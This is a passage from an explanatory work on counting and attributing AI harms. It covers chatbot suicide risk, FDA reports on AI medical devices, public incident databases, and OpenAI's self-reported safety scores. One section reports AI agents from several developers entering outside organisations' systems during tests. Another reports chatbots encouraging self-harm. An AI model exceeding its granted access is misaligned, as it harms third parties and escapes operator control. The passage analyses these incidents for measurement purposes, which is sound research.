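So the fact that many people who died by suicide had recently used a chatbot is not evidence that chatbots raise the risk. The 27,000 figure isn't evidence in their favour either, because it estimates the deaths that would occur if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 2%, they would cause 540 more deaths a year among these users. Chance alone would move the yearly total by up to about 320 either way, so 540 extra deaths would be detectable if the background rate were known exactly. But a background rate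 of 9.2 instead of 9 would account for all of them.

The total would also hide any suicides that chatbots caused if they prevented as many others.

A small average effect is also weak evidence about any particular case. If deaths among users rise by 2%, the probability that chatbot use caused a randomly chosen one of those deaths is about 2%. But OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of messages in Adam Raine's conversations, so he was not a typical user, and the effect on people like him could be much larger than the average.

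### Are chatbot users at average risk?

The expected number of deaths depends heavily on who the users are. Suppose that 10% of the world's population is at high risk, with five times the suicide rate of everyone else. For the overall rate to be 9 per 100,000, the rate must be about 32 in the high-risk group and 6.4 among everyone else. The table shows how the expected number of deaths changes with the share of high-risk people among chatbot users, assuming that chatbots have no effect on anyone's risk. The last row uses the US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000.

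| Assumption about the 300 million users | Rate per 100,000 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at high risk | 7.7 | 23,100 |
| 10% at high risk, as in the population | 9.0 | 27,000 |
| 15% at high risk | 10.3 | 30,900 |
| Same risk as the US population | 14 | 42,000 |

Users could be sicker or healthier than the population. People who ask about their health may be sicker than average, and lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot because it is always available. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. Part of the link between poor mental health and heavy use in that study came from distressed people becoming dependent on the software, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would exaggerate the harm. But users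 also need a phone or computer and enough education to use it, so some will be healthier than the population.

Nobody seems to know how many people at high risk use chatbots for help with suicidal thoughts. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, August 2026) states that the rate at which people intend to seek such help was unknown. Its 58 participants all had clinically significant depression or anxiety, so the study can't show what share of users are at high risk.

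### What would measure an excess

Research on chatbots and suicide mostly collects allegations and experiences. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage, found at least three suicides or attempts in which the family or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. This attribution follows the expert's-judgement rule, except that a relative or a journalist often makes the judgement.

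The 2026 review of adolescent mental health also describes a survey of 3,466 American teenagers. In it, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Just over 60% had used conversational chatbots, so if the 14.7% refers to everyone surveyed, it amounts to nearly a quarter of users. These figures measure what teenagers remember chatbots saying, not how many hurt themselves as a result or how many would have done so anyway.

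Neither the survey nor the news review compares suicides among chatbot users with suicides among similar people who don't use chatbots, so neither can estimate excess suicides among users. A cohort study could estimate the excess by following both groups. A case-control study could compare the chatbot use of people who died by suicide with that of similar people who didn't, if the chat records for both groups were equally good. Record quality can differ because relatives who suspect a chatbot will search a dead teenager's phone more carefully than anyone searches a living teenager's phone.

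Comparing suicides before and after the removal of GPT-4o could not reliably show whether it had raised users' risk by 2%, even if all 300 million people had been using it. In that case, there would be 13,770 suicides in the half-year before the removal and 13,500 in the half-year after, a difference of 270. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 320, and suicide rates also vary with the season.

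OpenAI would learn more by studying the people whose messages its systems flag. Suppose there were a million such users with 20 times the average suicide rate, and GPT-4o had raised their risk by 20%. There would be 1,080 suicides in a half-year with GPT-4o and 900 in a half-year without it, a difference about twice what chance would produce. The company would need to match its accounts to death records and flag messages in the same way before and after the change.

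### When AI joins a surgical device

Medical devices already have a reporting system. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

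Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* used these reports to examine the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, added software that uses machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest safe path between two points.

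| | Before the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About 3 years | About 4 years |
| Reports of malfunctions and adverse events | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports per year | About 3 | About 25 |
| People injured | 1 | At least 10 |

One injured patient argues in a lawsuit that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. This is the excess rule, with the older version as the comparison group. Reports per year rose about ninefold, but Reuters doesn't give the number of operations for either period. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would be unchanged. Surgeons and patients may also have become more willing to report problems.

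Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that TruDi "was in use in a surgery where an adverse event took place", and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Integra is right that MAUDE counts events by a rule close to "any harm after the exposure", so the reports can't prove a link, but they don't rule one out.

Two patients who had strokes have sued, and Acclarent denies their allegations. They say the same surgeon performed both operations. The strokes could reflect his technique, or he may have used TruDi more than most surgeons. To tell which, one would need to know how many operations he did with and without the system.

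Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed instruments in the wrong place. The machine learning that Acclarent described identifies anatomy and plans paths, so an investigator would first have to find out which component produced the wrong location. The best evidence would be the system's recordings from each operation, replayed with the AI functions on and off. Comparing injuries per operation between the two versions, preferably for the same surgeons, would then show whether there were excess injuries to explain.

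### Can a device report separate the software from the surgeon?

The coding system has separate categories for software problems, unexpected output and problems with how people used a device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied these categories to reports and safety notices about 903 AI devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Usage problems appeared for 12 of the recalled devices, software problems for 11 and output problems for 10. A device could fall into several categories, so these numbers don't divide the recalls between human and software error. Nine of the recalled devices had reports in the category for insufficient information.

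A report's category also reflects only someone's judgment of what happened. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) identifies several reports, from a set of 943 about AI devices, whose descriptions contradict their classification. Two were classed as deaths, both of people who used the same blood glucose monitor. One report described the death as unrelated to the monitor, and the other stated that nothing indicated the monitor was involved. Counting every user's death therefore gives two deaths, while accepting the descriptions gives zero.

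In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly came back negative, and the patient later needed an urgent procedure. The company, HeartFlow, reported an injury, then investigated and found that an analyst had made the mistake, not the software. The analyst's work was part of the service, so the injury belongs in a rate for the software and the people who run it, but not in a rate for the software alone.

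Manufacturers do most of these investigations themselves. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on the way data was displayed, and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some incidents. Medtronic declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion, though an independent reviewer with the original heart recordings could.

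A report alleged that Sonio Detect, Samsung Medison's prenatal ultrasound software, labelled fetal structures wrongly. The company said that the report "does not indicate any safety issue". The report doesn't mention any harm to a patient, but the software could have mislabelled structures without injuring anyone.

Many reports lack the basic facts needed to resolve such disputes. All 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied left out where the event happened, 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% were missing the date. These gaps were larger than in reports on medical devices in general.

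Reuters counted 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 events that attributed a similar share, 11%, to device problems, including algorithms. In 82% of the events, the problem was in getting the data the AI needed.

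The AI may have contributed to more than about a tenth of the problems, because a problem can have both human and software causes. If an operator takes a blurred image and the software accepts it without a warning, both contribute to any wrong diagnosis that results. The Macquarie researchers also found that human factors were more common in the events that harmed patients. Those events matter most for a harm rate, and they are the hardest to divide between the user and the software.

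Even the total depends on a judgement about which devices count as AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 events, including one death, for 36 devices. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that most regulators don't tag AI devices, and they doubted whether some devices on the FDA's list belonged there.

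### Errors that no single case can reveal

Some failures don't show up in individual reports, however complete the reports are. Babic and colleagues imagine software that estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the software gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. Detecting this error requires comparing predictions with outcomes across the whole group.

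A wrong output may also never reach the patient. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes two studies of a language model that advised clinicians in Kenya. In 16 clinics, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, or 7.8%. Clinicians kept 67 of these recommendations in their final notes. In 118 encounters, the model's advice fully removed an existing risk.

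The later study, a randomised trial with 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and its investigators judged no serious adverse event to be related to the model. The harm rate would be 7.8% if based on outputs and 4.6% if based on what clinicians wrote down. The trial detected no excess harm to patients, although it could have missed a small one.

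### When a test reaches the outside world

Language models can also act as agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. Between July and September 2026, companies disclosed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic and Meta blamed misconfigured tests.

An incident like this can be attributed to the model, the tester who set up the exercise, or the operator who ran the model and was responsible for supervising it. One company may be both tester and operator. The table counts each developer once, no matter how many systems its models entered.

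| Rule | Charged to models | Charged to testers | Charged to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the model whenever it entered an outside system | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge the tester when the company blames the test | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Charge the operator for whatever the model did | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Anthropic and Meta's explanation applies the expert's-judgement rule, with each developer judging its own model. The explanation may well be correct, but it lowers the count for their models from two to zero, leaving only Google's. Cotton Mather had a similar interest in the Boston deaths because he had promoted inoculation there. If Google's test was also misconfigured, the second rule would attribute no incidents to any model.

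A misconfigured test and a model's behaviour can both be necessary for the same intrusion. Suppose researchers run two models 1,000 times each in a test accidentally left open to the internet, and again in a properly sealed one.

| | Intrusions in the open test | Intrusions in the sealed test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 |

Sealing the test would have prevented all 30 of Model A's intrusions, and using Model B instead would have prevented 29. The tester's mistake and Model A's behaviour therefore each account for all or nearly all of the harm, just as smoking and asbestos can each fully account for the same lung cancer. If Model B had also intruded 30 times, changing the model would have made no difference, and blaming the test alone would be more reasonable.

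The harms attributed to a party must be divided by that party's own exposure. Model A's rate is 30 intrusions in 1,000 runs. If the tester misconfigured one test out of 50, the tester's error rate is 1 in 50. Dividing the tester's one mistake by the model's 1,000 runs would give 1 in 1,000, which is neither party's rate and would make the model look 30 times safer than it was.

Excluding these incidents would also make a model's rate less useful to customers who give agents internet access, because an open test may resemble their use more closely than a sealed one does. But if the model was told that every system it could reach was part of the exercise, the result may not apply to customers who give it no such permission.

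To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to know what instructions the model received, what access the tester meant to give it, and what access it actually had. The logs might show whether the model had evidence that it had reached a real organisation, and whether it stopped. Testing other models under the same conditions, but with simulated organisations instead of real ones, would help show how much of the result was specific to the model.

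## Trace how an incident reaches a public database

Outsiders rarely see such logs, so to count AI harms across many companies they usually turn to public databases, which volunteers and software compile mostly from news reports. A harm normally gets an entry only if somebody notices it, blames an AI system for it and gets the story published. The number of entries can therefore change even when the number of harms doesn't.

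### Two ways of collecting incidents

McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), says in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on it in 2018 because companies were repeating each other's mistakes. Anyone can submit an article, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment, so Uber's self-driving cars running red lights count as one.

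AIID's editors group all the articles about one event under a single incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. Incidents had about five reports on average, but the number ranged from 1 to 58, so counting reports instead of incidents mostly measures press coverage.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's articles come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two databases.

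| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the reports | Volunteers and editors | Software that scans the news |
| Who decides what counts | Editors | A language model |
| How reports become one entry | Editors group them by event | Software groups related articles that appear within four days |
| Entries in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. By early December 2026, the OECD site listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards together.

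The four-day window inflates the OECD's count. News of a death, the family's lawsuit and the company's response can be months apart, and each may become a separate entry. AIID's editors, by contrast, sometimes file several related events as one incident.

The OECD also describes a different method for entries from before November 2024, in which Event Registry detected and categorised the incidents. Unless the OECD has applied its newer method to the older articles, part of any rise in recorded incidents between 2024 and 2025 may come from the change in method.

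A language model also sorts AIID's incidents by cause and type of harm. According to the AI Incident Database, automating this work helps because the number of incidents could grow quickly and because researchers can re-sort old incidents when the categories change. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the results, reports that about half of the incidents were intentional. A total count of AIID's incidents therefore includes both crimes that people committed with AI and failures of the AI itself.

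### The six filters

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass to become a database entry. A useful case to trace through these filters is the death of Bowen Wan, the engineer whose parents say ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her epilepsy drug.

Someone must first detect the harm. People notice a death, but a person who is refused a loan because a model misjudged her postcode may never learn that anything went wrong. Someone must then attribute the harm to the AI system. Nothing in Wan's recorded cause of death suggests that a chatbot was involved, so if nobody had read her conversations, her death would have looked like any other from epilepsy.

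Those conversations also had to be saved, which is the recording filter. Companies hold the best records of most AI failures, but McGregor points out that they have a reason not to write detailed ones, because people who sue them can demand the documents. Many companies instead keep complaints and bug reports that they don't label as harms.

A record must then reach someone who will report it. Wan's parents disclosed theirs by suing. Companies seldom volunteer the information, and when the law requires them to report serious incidents, the reports mostly go to regulators, not the public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 known incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. The low share doesn't prove concealment, because these filings need to cover only what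 matters to investors. But with so few incidents disclosed by companies, databases depend on families, journalists and courts for most of their material.

The fifth filter is whether the database picks up the published report. Mengesha and colleagues call this step "capture", but here the word covers all six filters. Allmendinger's team merged AIID, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository into 9,001 incidents. Of these, 6,129, or about two thirds, came only from the OECD monitor, so AIID and AIAAIC apparently left out most of the incidents that had reached the news. Their editors may have rejected some, and others may be duplicates that the researchers failed to match.

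The gap can be even wider for a single topic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Because duplicates were removed, an incident in two databases is presumably counted under only one, so AIID may hold more than 47.

Finally, the report must fit the database's scope. A driverless car that runs a red light without hitting anyone counts as an incident in AIID but would probably be a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

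### How moderate losses multiply

Mengesha and colleagues don't estimate how many harms pass each filter, so these numbers are only an illustration. If 70% pass each one, the share that reaches the database is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 12%

If each pass rate rises from 70% to 75%, the share becomes 18%. The database then has 50% more entries, although nobody has suffered additional harm.

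The pass rates also differ between harms. Suppose that chatbots give 1,000 people shocking replies, and a lender's software unfairly marks down another 1,000.

| Filter | Shocking replies that pass | Left of 1,000 | Unfair credit scores that pass | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 90% | 900 | 40% | 200 |
| Recording | 100% | 900 | 50% | 100 |
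| Disclosure | 80% | 720 | 20% | 20 |
| Pick-up by the database | 70% | 504 | 50% | 10 |
| Scope | 100% | 504 | 100% | 10 |

The two harms are equally common, but the database would contain 50 times as many shocking replies. Most of that difference arises before any editor sees a report, so better editing could do little to reduce it.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms that reach a public database most easily are sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. One example is a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. Bias revealed by a lawsuit has a moderate chance of getting there. Slow and diffuse harms rarely do, especially when they affect poor or remote communities and nobody keeps records.

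The press sources fit this pattern. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the outlets with the most reports in AIID were the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times. 47% of the incidents in AIAAIC's collection were in the United States alone. Neither finding shows that Americans suffer more AI harm than other people.

### Twelve entries, or 110,025 harms

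Mengesha and colleagues tested the databases on one kind of harm. They looked for conversations in which an American sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to find matching entries in AIID and estimate how many harms each one covered. They also used it to find matches in the OECD's data, then removed duplicates and composite entries, which report a pattern or an estimate covering many cases instead of one event.

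| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD: separate cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| OECD: harms in those cases | 1 | 4 |

Matching AIID entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold. Both 2024 entries described individual suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three described safety tests in which researchers had drawn out bad replies, and three were composites.

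Two composites account for almost all of the increase in harms. One covered chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other covered OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

That estimate is a poor basis for counting harms by chatbots. It covers people in distress whether or not ChatGPT answered them badly, so it is closer to a background rate than a count of harms. Its date is also misleading. The language model counted the harms under 2025 because OpenAI published the figure in October 2025, but many users were presumably in similar distress in 2024.

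If we count only the individual cases, AIID's total rises from two to six and the OECD's from one to three. Both tripled, but this is weak evidence of a real increase because the databases draw on many of the same news stories. Even if nothing had changed between the two years, eight cases would split at least as unevenly as two and six nearly three times in ten by chance. Mengesha and colleagues instead estimated the trend from surveys and usage data.

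The cleaned counts are also far below the number of conversations the researchers set out to measure. Adam Raine's death, for example, counts as one case, though it followed months of conversations with ChatGPT.

Editors have no simple rule for avoiding composites. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Giving each family its own entry would come closer to a count of harms than a single entry for the whole scandal, which hides the number of victims, but reporters often don't describe the families separately. A researcher using either database should therefore separately report the number of matching entries, the number of individual cases among them, and any estimates taken from composites.

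### Why the counts cannot rank products

Cybernews, a security news site, analysed AIID's incidents for 2025. Voice&Data reports that ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 346 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. The analysis did not adjust for how much people used each product, so these counts don't show that ChatGPT is three times as dangerous as its competitors.

Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main AI services at between 60% and 75%. The other three products together therefore had at most 40% of the traffic, but 33 of the 68 mentions, or 49%. By this rough adjustment, they were named at least 1.4 times as often as ChatGPT relative to their traffic.

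Even a crude adjustment for use reverses the comparison, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT is safer. Web traffic figures leave out phone apps and the use of Gemini inside Google's search engine, and the 35 mentions of ChatGPT include copyright disputes in German courts as well as mental health cases.

Most of the 346 entries named no product. More than half of the 346, 179, involved deepfakes, which are fake but realistic audio, images or video of real people, and the victim of a deepfake scam rarely knows which software the criminal used. If 25 of the unnamed entries involved Grok, Grok would have more entries than ChatGPT.

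Even the yearly total varies by source. RockCyber, a consultancy, cites the 2026 AI Index's count of 362 AIID incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The difference of 16 between 346 and 362 may only reflect incidents that editors added later, but it is larger than the number of entries that mention Claude.

### Media attention and under-reporting

When the public becomes more interested in AI, journalists cover more of its failures and the databases grow, but as those failures become routine, journalists ignore more of them. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both effects and suspect that under-reporting "heavily dominates".

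The incident index averages four kinds of data, each set to 1 in its first year where possible: AIID incidents, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about the content and accounts they act on. The usage index is built in a similar way from the numbers of users and messages, computing volume, and companies' spending on AI models.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.8 |
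| Usage index | 1 | 19.3 |
| Incidents relative to usage | 100% | 20% |

Leaving out any one source changes the last figure to between 11% and 31%, so the fall doesn't depend on a single source. But it could come from less complete recording. If the databases and courts recorded 10% of harms in 2023 and only 2% in 2025, the harm rate per use would not have changed. Such a large drop in recording seems unlikely for deaths, which still lead to lawsuits and headlines, but more plausible for invented facts and rude replies, which were news in 2023 and are now ordinary. If media attention had instead doubled the share recorded, the true rate would have fallen to 10% of its 2023 level.

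The usage index also covers different activities from the incident index. It tracks companies' spending on AI models, whereas around half of AIID's incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. A company that spends more on a model to process its invoices doesn't create more opportunities for deepfake fraud. So the fact that incidents roughly doubled over the two years while spending grew 25-fold doesn't necessarily mean that AI became much safer.

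The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This too could mean that AI systems cause less harm per use, or only that journalists are writing more about other aspects of AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some took up a growing share of coverage, while others declined or came and went.

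Drug safety gives some idea of how large routine under-reporting can be. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of drug side effects that go unreported. The median was 94%, even though drug regulators have long had systems for collecting such reports. Most people harmed by AI have no comparable place to report it, so the databases probably miss most AI harms as well. The 94% figure does not justify multiplying AIID's total by 17, because a fatal car crash and an unfair credit score have very different chances of being recorded.

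Under-reporting therefore almost certainly makes the databases' totals too low. Whether it also distorts the trend depends on how the share of incidents recorded has changed over time, which Trout and colleagues speculate about but do not measure.

### When one reporter drives the total

A few people submit much of what is in AIID. When Agarwal and Nene examined its 657 incidents in May 2024, seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for 70%. One editor, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 149 incidents, or 23%. If neither he nor anyone else had submitted those, the total could have been nearly a quarter lower, even with the same AI systems in use. The number of contributors has since grown, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named ones, but most contributors come across incidents in their ordinary reading instead of searching for them.

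A company can have the same effect. In 2024 OpenAI ended a feature that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, and removed the links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it reported taking on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues left them out of their index. Including them would have made the end of one feature look like a surge in harmful content in 2024 and a sharp improvement in 2025.

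Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had supplied most of the AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material that the US clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, received in 2025. Amazon had reportedly found the material in data it collected for training AI. If so, most of the reports came from one company's search for existing images and don't show how many new ones people made with AI. To judge a rise in such reports, a reader would need counts from each company that separate material found in training data from material generated by AI.

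Crash reports also come mostly from one source. Mengesha and colleagues found that Waymo accounted for 68% of the driverless-car crash reports to the US road safety regulator, but only about 49% of the industry's miles. If both shares covered the same period, Waymo would have had 2.2 times as many reports per mile as all the other companies combined. Its cars might crash more often, but it might also drive more on busy city streets or report minor scrapes more thoroughly.

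### What the databases are good for

The databases can supply a lower bound on the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database with some double counting probably falls short of the true total. That is reasonable for most harms, but the 10,014 harms in their search are a poor lower bound because they depend on composites and because AIID accepts allegations and near misses. The six individual cases from 2025 are a safer minimum for the number of people whose experiences fit the search, but someone would still have to check each case before saying that a chatbot had caused six harms.

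Incident databases also help researchers spot new kinds of harm, since one well-documented case can show that a harm is possible. TIME reports that incidents involving the way people interact with AI, including "ChatGPT psychosis", rose in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell. The rise doesn't show how common such harms are, but it gives researchers a reason to measure them.

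The articles behind each entry often contain details that a count leaves out. Richards and colleagues accept that press reports rarely explain a technical failure well enough for engineers to learn from it, but they used the reports to study how companies, victims and lawmakers responded. They found that deepfakes with no known maker had prompted some of the strongest demands for new laws.

Case details can also help operators of AI systems decide what to check. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun. Armed police then handcuffed him. Another school with the same detector could use that report to test what its staff and the police would do after a false alarm.

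## Judge a harm rate that the developer reports about its own system

The people who compile public databases learn of ChatGPT's failures mostly from journalists and lawsuits. OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT each week and can search their conversations for signs of distress, so its figures can cover harms that never reach the news. But the company also decides what counts as a harm, who grades the cases and which results to publish, while it defends itself in court against families who blame ChatGPT for a death.

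### What the 0.15% counts

On 27 October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder applied this share to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's estimate later helped to increase the AI Incident Database's total.

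The 0.15% is the share of people in distress, not the share of bad replies, so it can only be the denominator of a harm rate. OpenAI published only the change in the share of bad replies, not the share itself. It estimated that replies about self-harm and suicide fell short of its desired behaviour 65% less often after it updated the GPT-5 model.

A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such exchange a week, ChatGPT would still give 42,000 bad replies a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

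OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 0.15% figure for users doesn't include implicit signs, so readers can't combine the two figures to work out how many such messages each person sends.

The 0.15% also depends on how well OpenAI's software detects these conversations. The software can miss real cases and include others by mistake, so very different situations can produce the same share. The table shows two such situations for a million users.

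| | Many false alarms | Many missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Users who express suicidal intent | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 800 | 1,500 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | 700 | 0 |
| Total flagged | 1,500 (0.15%) | 1,500 (0.15%) |

The false positives in the middle column come from an error rate of only 0.07%, but they make up nearly half of the flagged users because so many users have no suicidal intent. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, and that small differences in method can noticeably change its estimates. It did not publish either error rate.

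### Who wrote the definition, and who graded

OpenAI wrote the case definition in guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the replies the company does and does not want. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and more than 170 clinicians from a network OpenAI assembled helped in other ways, such as writing ideal replies or rating the model's. A reply counts as "undesired" if it departs from the guide, whether or not it hurts anyone, and a reply that follows the guide may still come before a death.

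The company reported three results for self-harm and suicide.

| What OpenAI tested | Versions compared | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent live traffic | October GPT-5 and August GPT-5 | Not stated | 65% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 hard conversations | October GPT-5 and August GPT-5 | Software | 91% desired, up from 77% |
| A sample of 630 from hard conversations | October GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Clinicians | 52% fewer undesired replies |

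The second result means that undesired replies fell from 23% to 9%, or by 61%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it says the error rates don't represent normal traffic. It would therefore be wrong to multiply 9% by 1.2 million people and report 108,000 bad replies a week.

Choosing hard cases can also make the newer model look better than it is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical report released the same day, says that the company built such tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. Suppose that two versions each mishandle 5% of all conversations, and that their failures are unrelated. If a tester collects 1,000 conversations that the older version mishandled, the older version will score 0% on them and the newer one about 95%, though neither is better. OpenAI's test can't have been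 this extreme, since the August version scored 77%, but a weaker form of the same effect could account for part of the improvement. Testers could avoid this effect by choosing cases based on what the user wrote, without looking at how any model replied.

The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the software, but the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. If half the replies were undesired, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. The disagreement wouldn't favour either model if the clinicians didn't know which one had written each reply, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they knew.

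### The same two models, tested again

On 12 November 2025, sixteen days later, OpenAI published scores for its next models in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), and included the August and October versions of GPT-5 for comparison. The table compares these scores with the October figures. Both system cards divide self-harm cases into those where users express intent and those where users ask for instructions.

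| Test | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October post, self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| October card, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| November card, intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | None |
| October card, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| November card, instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 60% |

On intent, the category closest to the 0.15%, the whole improvement disappeared. OpenAI gives no reason. It may have changed the conversations or the grading software, and it had warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable. The change could also be due to chance, depending on how many conversations were in each set, which OpenAI didn't publish. A difference of four points between the two scores for the October model would be too large to blame on chance if each set had 1,000 conversations, but unremarkable if each had 200.

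The November card also reports early measurements from live use, where OpenAI gave different users different models. These didn't always match the test results. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than the October model on the mental health test, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania (88.3% against 94.4%). In live use it seemed to do slightly better, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in that result. For self-harm, the live measurements showed no difference between the two models. A score on hard conversations may therefore not show even whether the harm rate for ordinary users is rising or falling.

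To its credit, OpenAI published these results although several made the new model look worse than the old one.

OpenAI has disclosed less about prevalence. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of how many express suicidal intent. If the share was still 0.15%, the number of people had risen to more than 1.35 million. The update also describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

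*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows how closely the language in simulated tests resembles what real users write. The study uses 20,000 real conversations instead. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot, so this is also largely a company's account.

### What Anthropic publishes

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its own scores for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of longer simulated conversations. In a third test, the model took over real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and it responded appropriately in 91% of them.

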